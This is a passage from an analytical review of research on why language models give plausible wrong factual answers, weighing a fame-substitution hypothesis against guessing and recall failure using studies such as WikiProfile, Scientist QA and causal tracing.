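Chance works differently for co-occurrence, because a director picked at random would hardly ever appear in the same article as a given film, while the right director nearly always would. So even the 5% to 10% for films may be more than chance would give. ChatGPT's wrong directors typically shared two articles with the film, so many of them probably had some connection with it. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model might name a film's producer instead of its director. That is a better candidate for substitution than naming any famous director, because the model would be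 answering "Who is associated with this film?" For most of the weaker models, however, the typical wrong director shared no article with the film.

Ni and colleagues say their findings are correlational, and they did not check whether a model could give the right answer in another setting. They also found that models were more confident in wrong answers about films and songs when the name they gave co-occurred often with the subject, and they used this pattern to correct the models' confidence.

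### When the subject is famous

The subject's fame has a different effect from the answer's fame. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted Llama 3 8B's answers into correct ones, errors that rest on an association with the subject, and other errors. From the least to the most popular subjects, the share of correct answers rose from 5% to 52%, errors of association rose from 1% to 14%, and other errors fell from 94% to 34%.

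Errors of association were thus fourteen times as common with popular subjects, where they made up 14 of 48 errors (29%). This makes sense, because a model learns few associations with a person who rarely appears in its training data. Rare subjects are therefore a poor place to look for this sort of substitution, even though models make most of their mistakes on them. Hu, Tong and colleagues, by contrast, found that fame did not raise the error rate in their questions about scientists.

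For some kinds of fact, popularity hardly matters. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examined models assigning standard medical codes to phrases in clinical notes. How often the models invented a code for a concept was almost uncorrelated (−0.04) with how often that concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. But a medical code is an arbitrary string of digits, so a model that can describe a disease accurately may never have learned its code. An invented code is also not a plausible wrong answer in the sense used here.

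### Making the wrong options more famous

Unlike its rivals, the hypothesis predicts that a more prominent wrong answer should cause more errors on facts that the model can state elsewhere. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. They had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers to each question in a set with known answers. They used these to build several multiple-choice versions of each question that differed only in how popular the three wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views.

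Their headline results largely follow from the design of the test. When every wrong option was more popular than the right one, the correlation between being correct and choosing a popular option was −0.89 in one model. In a group of five models, 99.8% of the errors on questions the models could answer without options were choices of a more popular name. When all the wrong options are more popular than the right one, even a model that chooses at random will pick a more popular name every time it is wrong.

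Three small models did not lose accuracy when the wrong options were more popular than the right answer. On questions that require a model to combine several facts, Llama 3 8B scored 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% when all of them were more popular than the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B went from 41.0% to 42.0%, and Gemma 2 9B from 29.3% to 33.6%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that world-famous names with little connection to the question may be easier to rule out than less famous ones that fit it. If so, a famous name misleads a model only when it also fits the question.

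Accuracy did fall, by 3 to 6 points in these three models and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, when one very popular wrong option appeared with two of middling popularity. Larger models lost accuracy even when all three wrong options were popular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.3% when the wrong options were less popular than the right answer, 65.1% when they were random and 58.7% when they were more popular. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 64.6%, 62.8% and 55.4%. With 874 questions, differences of about nine points are too large to be chance, and since the question and the right answer stayed the same, the wrong options must have caused them. This is the best evidence that popular wrong options can mislead a fairly capable model.

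It is less clear whether the models knew the right answers. Abdallah and colleagues selected the questions that five small models had answered correctly without any options, then added popular wrong options. The models got only 52% of them right. The paper does not give the score on the same questions with less popular options, and small models are often bad at multiple-choice questions of any kind, so the format may explain some of the drop.

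The researchers also point out that about 29% of the errors with popular options were on questions that the same model got right with unpopular ones. This would be good evidence if few questions went the other way. But Llama 3 8B scored 45.5% with popular options and 44.9% with unpopular ones, so it got at least as many questions right only with popular options as it did only with unpopular ones.

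### Controlling what the model reads

Researchers who study finished models have to estimate what text the models were trained on. Some have tried to avoid this by estimating the text's effect instead, or by writing the training text themselves.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, used statistics to study BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words and whose training text is known. They tested whether it would complete "Barack Obama was born in" with the place that appears most often alongside Obama in that text, such as Chicago, regardless of the relation the sentence states. The researchers' prompts included sentences that name a different relation, such as "is not the capital of". They estimated that this tendency accounted for about 18.5% of the predictions of the smaller version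 of BERT and 19.8% of those of the larger one. The estimate assumes that they measured everything relevant, which they concede nobody can test.

According to Lehmann and colleagues, Kang and Choi (2023) showed that co-occurrence can also mislead more recent language models. In *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) planted misleading associations in chains of clues that lead to an unnamed person or thing. GPT-4 found the right answer 62% of the time, though the difficulty of following a long chain may explain some of its failures.

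In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) controlled the training text to learn when a common fact overrides a rarer one with similar wording. In one example, a model asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning names Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, because "machine learning" has overshadowed "African".

Capitals can illustrate how they measure this. Suppose that a model's training text contains many sentences of the form "The famous city of Australia is Sydney" and a few of the form "The capital city of Australia is Canberra". The sentences share most of their words, and only "famous" and "capital" tell the model which answer to give. Zhang and colleagues define the relative hallucination rate as

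$$R=\frac{P(\text{Sydney}\mid\text{capital})}{P(\text{Sydney}\mid\text{famous})}$$

If the model answers "Sydney" to 30% of the questions about the capital and 90% of those about the famous city, then $R$ is one third. If $R$ is 1, asking about the capital instead of the famous city doesn't make "Sydney" any less likely.

They then trained models on sentences made of randomly chosen tokens, so that no outside knowledge could interfere. The common pattern appeared 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 times as often as the rare one. They found that

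$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $P$ is the ratio of common to rare sentences, and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the results. Under this law, every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to $R$, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 does as much harm as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The law can only hold over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and an error rate cannot.

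The rate rose in the same way with model size and with the length of the shared wording relative to the distinctive word. Zhang and colleagues used the fitted law to predict the error rates of other models after further training on invented facts, and their predictions were off by 8% on average. For a true rate of 50%, for example, an error of that size would mean predicting 46% or 54%.

These experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation with page views, because the researchers controlled how often each sentence appeared. Every sentence the models read was true by the rules of the artificial data, so the models cannot have copied their errors from it.

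Whether this is attribute substitution depends on what counts as an easier question. The model responds as if a word were missing from the prompt. Without "capital", for example, "the capital city of Australia" becomes a request for a city in Australia. The weak reading of the hypothesis would count this as substitution, but the process depends on how often similar wording appeared in the model's training data and need not involve fame. It is closer to the errors on trick questions where a condition is ignored, such as the one about Moses and the Ark.

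Informed guessing could also explain some of the results from natural language. In one set of training examples, five statements about unrelated events ended with "Dubai" and one with "Istanbul". The events gave no clue to the place, so "Dubai" was the best guess for a model that had not memorised the exception. The model had seen the right answer in training but may not have stored it.

The effect of size seems to contradict Lehmann and colleagues, who found that larger models relied less on surface cues, but the studies differ in how much the training text revealed about the key words. In the artificial sentences, the answer depended on one rare word, and nothing else in the training text showed that it mattered. Ordinary text gives a large model many chances to learn what "population" or "capital" means. A larger model may therefore overgeneralise more from scarce examples and still make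 better use of a word it has met in thousands of contexts.

### When models make the same mistake

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, two models would have agreed only about a third of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

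*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. One reason may be that better models no longer make careless mistakes, so their remaining errors are on questions with an especially attractive wrong answer. Another possible reason is that some wrong answers are nearly right, and better models are more likely to choose those.

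In yes-or-no tests, models can agree on an error without sharing any particular wrong idea. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models accept the same false claim. If they do so with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both will accept a given false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

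Suppose two models each accept a quarter of all false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept about 6% of the claims. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity and found a correlation of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. At those correlations, both models would accept about 11% and 13% of the claims, respectively. More than half of the shared errors at the lower correlation would therefore be expected by chance, because each model makes many mistakes.

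Models even agree on questions that have no true answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts, such as the "Peterson interaction" in physics, and mark one option in each as correct. Other models, and the same model in a new conversation, then answered the questions. They chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When the model writing a question had first written a paragraph about the invented concept, the figure rose to 86%, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph.

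The Peterson interaction doesn't exist, so the models can't have read a popular misconception about it or failed to recall a fact about it. Similar training seems to make models treat similar answers as plausible. Anyone can see some of the clues. For example, in the questions based on a paragraph, the marked option was often the longest. When the researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves, they also beat chance, but they did much worse than the models.

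Agreement between models therefore does not favour substitution over the other explanations. Models that use the same shortcut will make the same mistakes, but so will models that have read the same false statements or that guess from the same clues. Shared errors would support substitution if the models gave the same famous wrong answer even where few texts state it, and if each could give the right answer in another setting.

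## Does a model hold the right fact when it gives the wrong one?

A model that substitutes fame for the property asked about would name Sydney as Australia's capital, but so would a sensible guesser. We can tell the two apart only if the model could have named Canberra. This makes the definition for models stricter than Kahneman's theory, which also covers questions whose answers people never knew, such as the one about break-up rates.

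Researchers have to infer whether a model holds a fact from what the model does, because they can't look the fact up as they would in a database. One way is to check how much probability the model gave the right answer when it produced a wrong one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that in a substantial fraction of wrong answers, the model had given the right answer a non-trivial probability, and that this fraction rises with model size. This suggests that the model held the right fact, but a model guessing blindly among five Australian cities when asked for the capital would also give Canberra a 20% probability.

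### Completing a passage from Wikipedia

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test, WikiProfile, to separate facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to produce. The test uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which is probably in the training data of every major model. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

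Two of the ten questions about each fact measure encoding. The first gives the model the opening of the article, up to the words "along with bassist", and has the model continue it. The second gives the model much the same passage, followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. The passages average 116 words, and the model must answer without thinking first.

Four more questions, asked without the passage, test whether the model *knows* the fact. Two are direct questions that ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two are reverse questions that ask which band he formed. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

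Every model answered every question eight times. If $g(q)$ is the share of gradable answers to question $q$ that were right, the definitions are

$$\text{encoded: }\max_{q\in E}g(q)>\tfrac12\qquad\qquad\text{known: }\min_{q\in Q}g(q)>\tfrac12$$

where $E$ contains the two passage questions and $Q$ the four questions without a passage. A fact counts as encoded if the model usually succeeds on at least one question in $E$, and as known only if it usually succeeds on all four in $Q$.

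Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google, most of them from 2025. The table gives the percentage of facts in each category for five of these models.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
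| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

(In a few remaining cases, a model could not complete the passage but answered the four questions correctly with thinking.)

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in the test, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of such failures in models trained to think. For GPT-5, these failures made up 33.7% of the facts, and thinking recovered 64% of them (21.5 percentage points).

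The definitions create part of this gap, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds on one question out of two, but counts as knowing it only if it succeeds on four out of four. Suppose a model passed each of the four questions on 92% of the facts, and its failures were unrelated. It would pass all four on only $0.92^4$, or 72%, of them, which is about Gemini 3 Pro's score.

The reverse questions also account for much of the gap. GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions on 74%. Asking for the capital of Australia would normally be a direct question, since texts tend to name the country first. The relevant failure rate for errors like "Sydney" is therefore about 17% of encoded facts, rather than the 35% for all four questions together. That is still a large share of facts to get wrong when the model could produce them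 elsewhere.

Models have trouble with reversed facts, a known problem called the reversal curse. But in the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions but cannot always produce it. A list of options may instead let the model work in the familiar direction. It can check each band to see whether Paterson was its bassist, which amounts to answering the direct question.

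Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. In the best models, then, many mistakes about obscure subjects are failures of recall, although researchers have often taken such mistakes as a sign of missing knowledge. Substitution is therefore possible even on obscure questions.

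Thinking helped most with the rare facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for these, compared with 11 for the popular ones. It is not obvious why thinking should help with a question that takes only one step, but Calderon and colleagues think that it mainly helps a model reach a fact it has already encoded. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded, but at most about 20% of those it had not. The models trained to think also became more consistently right, which would not happen if thinking only made their answers more varied and some happened to be right. Calderon and colleagues concede that the comparison of encoded and unencoded facts doesn't rule out inference from related facts, since a model that has not encoded one fact about a band may well lack the related facts too.

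The benefit may depend on training. When the researchers simply prompted the Gemma models to reason step by step, the models more often gave at least one right answer in eight attempts, but their answers became less reliable.

### Does completing the passage prove that the fact is stored?

The passage could help a model guess the answer as well as remember it. For example, a passage about a Glasgow band of the 1980s rules out most of the world's bassists. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose only names that a reader could not guess from the passage, and further checks removed nearly two-thirds of its choices. But using Gemini to judge which names are guessable does not measure how often other models guess them correctly.

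*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) raises a more general doubt in its title. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication of that paper's experiment. The researchers found passages for which a model with about a billion parameters reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly when given the first 25. They then removed every exact copy of 1,000 such passages from the training data to test whether a model trained without those copies could still complete the passages.

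That finding is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove that a particular document was in the training data, but less of one for WikiProfile. Many of the passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions, and a model could learn the wording from those versions. Similarly, a model could learn who played bass in Love and Money from a page other than the Wikipedia article, but it would still have stored the fact.

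The results would be misleading only if models often completed facts they had never read. Two findings suggest that this is uncommon. Gemma 3 1B completed only 14% of the facts, so most cannot be guessed from general plausibility alone, although a larger model would guess better. The best models also still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, which requires all eight answers to be right. A model choosing at random between two equally plausible bassists would name the right one all eight times with a probability of 1 in 256. A confident guess that happened to be right would still pass, and testing models on passages about events after their training would give a direct estimate of how often that happens.

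The opposite mistake is to count a right answer as wrong. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before further training and apparently incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of the cases, the problem was the answer's format or length, not the fact. A prompt with four examples recovered 90% of them. That study compared answers with the expected text word for word, whereas the WikiProfile graders were language models that accepted different wordings. Two such graders agreed on 98.2% of a sample. Still, only an answer that names the wrong thing can be a case of substitution.

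### Supplying the first token of the answer

People with a name on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear how it begins. Sok and colleagues, whose uncertainty measurements suggested that the first answer token was the critical one, gave the same kind of hint to 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They wrote the first token of the right answer into the model's reply and let the model continue.

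The main results exclude single-token answers, because the hint would reveal the whole answer. On the remaining questions, from three English datasets, the hint corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of each model's errors. It also caused Llama 3.1 70B to lose 4% of its right answers and the smallest Gemma model to lose 37% of the few it had.

The improvement depended on the hint being right. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by about 23 percentage points on average. Sok and colleagues then tried a plausible wrong token, the one the model rated most likely among the wrong ones. On trivia questions where Llama 3.1 8B had such a token, its accuracy was 66% without a hint, 86% with the right token and 52% with the plausible wrong one.

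The right first token is also a clue, however. Someone who has no idea which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could guess Paris after hearing that it begins with P. Sok and colleagues therefore controlled for this clue in four of the models. They used questions where the right first token was not among the model's leading candidates, and paired each with another question that had the same type of answer. The model tried to answer each question twice, once after the right first token for that question and once after the right first token for its partner.

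The analysis focused on pairs in which the model had originally given the two starts similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7. Every token was right for one question and wrong for the other, so tokens that are easy to continue in any context could not distort the result. The four models were more confident after the right token on 60% to 67% of the questions, where chance would be 50%. A model that used the hint only as information should have continued either start with equal confidence.

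To get a sense of the size of this effect, suppose that a model recognises the right start on a share $r$ of the questions and has no preference on the rest. Then

$$r+\frac{1-r}{2}=0.67$$

and $r$ is about a third. At 60%, it is a fifth. So there are signs of hidden knowledge on a substantial minority of these questions, and they were the ones where the model had hardly considered the right start.

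Even this may be an overestimate, because "P" leads naturally to a plausible Olympic city, while a token from another question might lead to an awkward answer that the model would doubt anyway. Matching the probabilities of the first tokens reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the preference was about as strong in pairs where both wrong tokens had led to the right type of answer.

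The researchers also let two of the models answer each missed question 16 times with thinking, and recorded whether any attempt succeeded. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded at least once on 77% of the missed questions that it had answered correctly with the hint, compared with 59% of all missed questions. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62% and 47%. Sok and colleagues treat one success as a sign that the fact is encoded, which is a looser standard than WikiProfile's. A model with a 5% chance of answering correctly on each attempt has a $1-0.95^{16}$, or 56%, chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

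Recognising a right start is also easier than finding one. Starting Llama 3.1 8B's answer to each question with each of 36 possible first characters, then choosing among the results by the model's own scores, improved accuracy only slightly. The right start usually scored higher than most of the alternatives but lower than the one the model had originally favoured. That is what would happen if a tempting answer were crowding out a stored one. But the researchers did not examine why the model favoured those starts, which could have been famous names, common words or something else.

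### Choosing between two similar scientists

Hu and colleagues, who wrote the everyday questions about tractors and mechanics, also tested whether models use facts that they can state separately. Their Scientist QA contains 2,925 questions in which the model must choose between two scientists.

The researchers started with Wikipedia-based profiles of 9,090 scientists and picked the pairs with the most similar careers. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that broadly fits both people, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. One question describes a prominent theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture, was a foreign member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

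In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. A model that gets both right has all the facts it needs to answer the main question.

The table shows results with and without much thinking, which for DeepSeek means its reasoning and ordinary chat modes. The last column is explained below.

| Model and amount of thinking | Wrong on the main question | Errors with both side questions right | Same, after allowing for lucky guesses |
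|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 78% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 80% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 58% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 61% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 36% | None |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 37.2% | 55% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 45% | 2% |

In between 36% and 80% of the errors, the model had answered both side questions correctly. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that many errors are failures to use knowledge the model has.

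But the side questions are yes-or-no questions, so a model that knows nothing has a 50% chance on each and a 25% chance of getting both right. A model that knows one of the facts and guesses the other gets both right half the time. The published counts make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Among a model's errors on the main question, let $B$, $O$ and $N$ be the numbers with both, one and neither of the side questions right. If the model either knows a fact or tosses a coin, the number of errors where it really knew both facts is

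$$K=B-O+N$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little thinking, the counts are 424, 266 and 9, so $K$ is 167. That is 24% of its 699 errors, compared with 61% before the correction.

The correction is rough. A model may give a wrong side answer because it holds a false belief, and in that case fewer of its right answers are luck. For Claude with more thinking, $K$ is negative, so the coin-toss assumption cannot be quite right there. The correction can also err in the other direction, because one of the two side questions always has the answer "no", and a model that answers "no" whenever it is unsure will get some of those right without holding the fact. The true shares are therefore uncertain, and the headline range of 36% to 80% is best read as an upper estimate. The evidence that models failed to use facts they held is strongest for Gemini, which made the fewest errors.

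Even a model that isn't guessing may hold a fact only weakly. If it assigns a 60% probability to Witten never having won the prize, it will answer the side question correctly, but it could still reasonably choose Einstein if the rest of the description seemed to fit him much better.

When the prompt included the full profiles of both scientists, error rates fell to between 0% and 3.4%, and six of the eight versions made no errors. The models could evidently compare two people and understand a phrase such as "never received" when given the facts. They had difficulty when they had to retrieve and apply the facts at the same time. But because the profiles supplied the facts, this result doesn't show that the models' own knowledge would have been enough. A better test of the fourth condition would put the model's own side answers into the prompt.

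Thinking removed about three-quarters of the errors in Claude and DeepSeek, but only an eighth in GPT-5.2. Gemini did slightly worse with more thinking. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may partly explain its low error rate.

Models made more errors when the only side question they missed was about the wrong scientist than when it was about the right one. With more thinking, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist 46% of the time in the first case and 32% in the second. A model that misses the fact that Einstein won the prize has no reason to rule him out, because the rest of the description fits him well.

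All eight versions got the same ten questions wrong, mostly ones about a scientist's education or awards. Hu and colleagues suggest that a common association misled every model in the same direction. When every model disagrees with the answer key, the key could also be wrong, although the researchers had already removed 33 invalid questions.

### How a frequent association could outweigh the right one

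Hu and colleagues offer a mathematical model of such errors, which they also applied to the car wash. It treats answering as two steps. The language model first picks out a *key*, meaning a feature of the prompt that suggests what the question is about. It then retrieves a *task*, meaning a relation that goes with that key. Together, the two form a path to an answer. For a prompt $z$, the probability of an answer $y$ is a weighted average over all the paths:

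$$P(y\mid z)=\sum_{k,t}P(k,t\mid z)\,P(y\mid z;k,t)$$

Their example is a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", with Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the options. A model can arrive at Einstein through his association with relativity, which the training text repeats constantly. To arrive at Fermi, the right answer, it has to take the words "did not" into account.

To get their result, Hu and colleagues assume, as they did for the car wash, that the prompt does not shift the odds between the two paths. Under this assumption, the model follows the path that was more frequent in training, and the words "did not" make no difference.

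This assumption cannot hold for most of the questions. Even the weakest model chose correctly on 63% of them, and adding the profiles to the prompt eliminated nearly all the errors. Hu and colleagues say the assumption applies only when the two keys rarely occurred together in training and the model never learned how one affects the other. But the training data of these models is secret, so nobody can tell beforehand which questions those are, and the theory can be made to fit almost any error after the fact.

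They also give a weaker version, in which the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each path by up to a factor of $B$. The shortcut paths are then certain to outweigh the right ones only if they were more than $B^2$ times as frequent. If $B$ is 3, for example, the prompt could triple the weight of the right path and cut the shortcut's weight to a third, so the shortcut would have to be more than nine times as frequent. This version is more realistic, but nobody has measured $B$.

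If the theory is right, a model could substitute one question for another without saving any effort, by answering the question that its training text most often linked to the same words. But choosing Einstein fits an ignored condition equally well, because a model that simply overlooked "did not" would make the same choice.

### When the wrong scientist is the more famous one

In the simplest version of the hypothesis, a model falls back on the most famous answer. Hu and colleagues tested this by scoring each scientist's fame from the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was more famous than the right one in 61.3% of the questions.

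All eight versions of the models erred less often when the wrong scientist was more famous. Claude with little thinking was wrong 17.4% of the time on these questions and 34.2% of the time on the others. For GPT-5.2 with more thinking, the figures were 8.2% and 13.5%. Questions involving at least one of the most famous 1% of the scientists were also easier than the rest.

Models chose the more famous scientist in only 45% to 50% of the cases where they got exactly one side question right. In those cases, a model had said either that both scientists won the prize or that neither did, so its own answers gave it no basis for a choice. If fame were the fallback, it should have chosen the more famous scientist most of the time. This result is the best answer to a possible objection that models know more about famous people, which could hide a real pull towards their names. For example, Einstein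 is easy to rule out because nearly every text about his career mentions his Nobel Prize.

Fame may be a poor cue for this kind of question. It is some evidence of a city's size, but little evidence of where a scientist studied. When the deciding clue is that someone *never* won a prize, the less famous person is even the more likely answer.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that models generally choose famous names. They are compatible with the narrower idea that a model chooses the name it associates most strongly with the description. Hu and colleagues favour that explanation, but they did not measure the association separately. They did not ask the models the easier question, which would be something like "Which of these two does the description bring to mind?"

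### Why a recall failure is not enough

In the strict sense, substitution requires a recall failure, since the model must have the right fact and not use it. But a recall failure can happen without substitution.

A model can hold the right fact and still give the wrong one when the right answer's probability is split among several wordings. Suppose that a model gives "United States" a probability of 20%, "USA" 15% and "America" 10%, while "Canada" gets 25%. The right country has 45% in total, but a program that takes the most probable option will write "Canada". *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* reports that the spread of probability over different wordings distinguishes these failures from comparable right answers. In these cases, the model has not replaced the original question with an easier one. A model that holds the right fact can also copy a popular misconception about it, because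 it can learn both from the same training data.

The content of the wrong answers would distinguish these cases, but Calderon and colleagues graded answers only as right or wrong and did not analyse which names the models gave instead. Researchers could start with the facts from their study that a model had encoded but failed to recall, and ask it an easier question about each in a separate conversation, such as "Name a musician associated with Love and Money." If the model named the band's singer, James Grant, and had also named Grant when asked for the bassist, that would look like substitution. If its wrong bassists had no connection with the band, some other explanation would be more likely.

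## How does a model retrieve a fact, and how can a wrong answer win?

A model that has stored "Canberra" as the capital of Australia may still answer "Sydney". Researchers have learned a good deal about how models get from a question to an answer by interfering with them while they complete simple factual sentences. Nearly all of this work uses sentences that the models complete correctly, so applying it to errors takes some inference.

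### Where a fact sits and how it travels

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called *causal tracing*. Their example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 should complete with "Seattle". They run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, they save the list of numbers that the model holds for each token at each layer.
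2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, and "Seattle" loses probability.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one of the saved lists.

If putting back a single list revives "Seattle", the information at that token and layer matters for the answer. The size of the effect is

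$$\text{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one list, at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At that token, restoring what the MLP layers had added recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP layers look up properties of the subject there, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

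Causal tracing locates information but doesn't show how it reaches the last position, where the model predicts the next token. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Mor Geva and colleagues studied this with *attention knockout*. Information can pass between tokens only through attention, so they blocked attention from the last position to certain earlier tokens and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They blocked several neighbouring layers at a time because information blocked in one layer could get through in the next.

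Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the right answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. The relation therefore seems to reach the last position before the subject information does.

Geva and colleagues proposed that recall takes three steps. Given "Beats Music is owned by", the early layers gather information about Beats Music at the last token of its name. Information about the relation, "is owned by", then moves to the last position in the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract "Apple" from the information about Beats Music.

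The early layers add a lot of information about the subject at its last token. The researchers translated the numbers at that token into words, and for "Iron Man" they got words such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Avenger". In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the contributions of early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling those of attention reduced it by less than 30%.

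The translation into words is only approximate, but it suggests that the model gathers loose associations along with facts. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". When the subject comes first, as in "Australia has the capital city of", the model gathers these facts and associations before it reaches the word "capital", so they presumably include Sydney however the sentence continues.

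The final step must therefore be selective. Just before attention drew out the right answer, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's representation suggested. In 68% of the prompts, the attention heads of at least one layer, taken together, ranked the model's eventual answer first. MLP layers did so in 31%. If heads reliably drew out only the attribute that the prompt asks for, it would be hard to explain how the model could ever answer Sydney.

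### Counting the votes

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) looked at individual heads and found many of them far less selective. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and 106 prompts such as "Fact: England has the capital city of".

Their method relies on the nearly linear step from the residual stream to the logits. If $c_i$ is what component $i$ adds at the last position, and $u_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ in the final step, then the token's logit is approximately

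$$z_t\approx\sum_i u_t\cdot c_i$$

The dot means we multiply matching numbers and add the products. We can think of $u_t\cdot c_i$ as the component's vote for the token, which can be negative. An attention head's output is a sum of what it copies from each earlier token, so the researchers could also split its vote by source. For example, in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one head's vote for "basketball" was about 1.4, of which 0.4 came from the name and 1.0 from the words about playing a sport.

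This let them sort heads into three types:

- **Subject heads** draw at least ten times as much of their vote for the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They vote for facts about the subject whatever the prompt asks. One still voted for "basketball" when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- **Relation heads** have the opposite ratio. They vote for many answers of the right kind, whatever the subject.
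- **Mixed heads** fall between the two and do both jobs.

Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of ten is somewhat arbitrary. MLP layers at the last position also raised the logits of many answers of the right kind, without raising the right answer more than the others. Excluding several components that lowered the right answer's logit, 18% of that logit came from subject heads, 24% from relation heads, 27% from mixed heads and 30% from MLP layers.

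For capitals, the votes that depend on the relation mattered most. The researchers removed the direct votes of one type of component at a time and measured the loss, which rises as the right answer's probability falls. Before any removal, the loss was 1.41, which corresponds to a typical probability of 24% for the right capital. It rose to about 2.4 (9%) without the direct votes of subject heads and to about 4.3 (1%) without those of relation heads.

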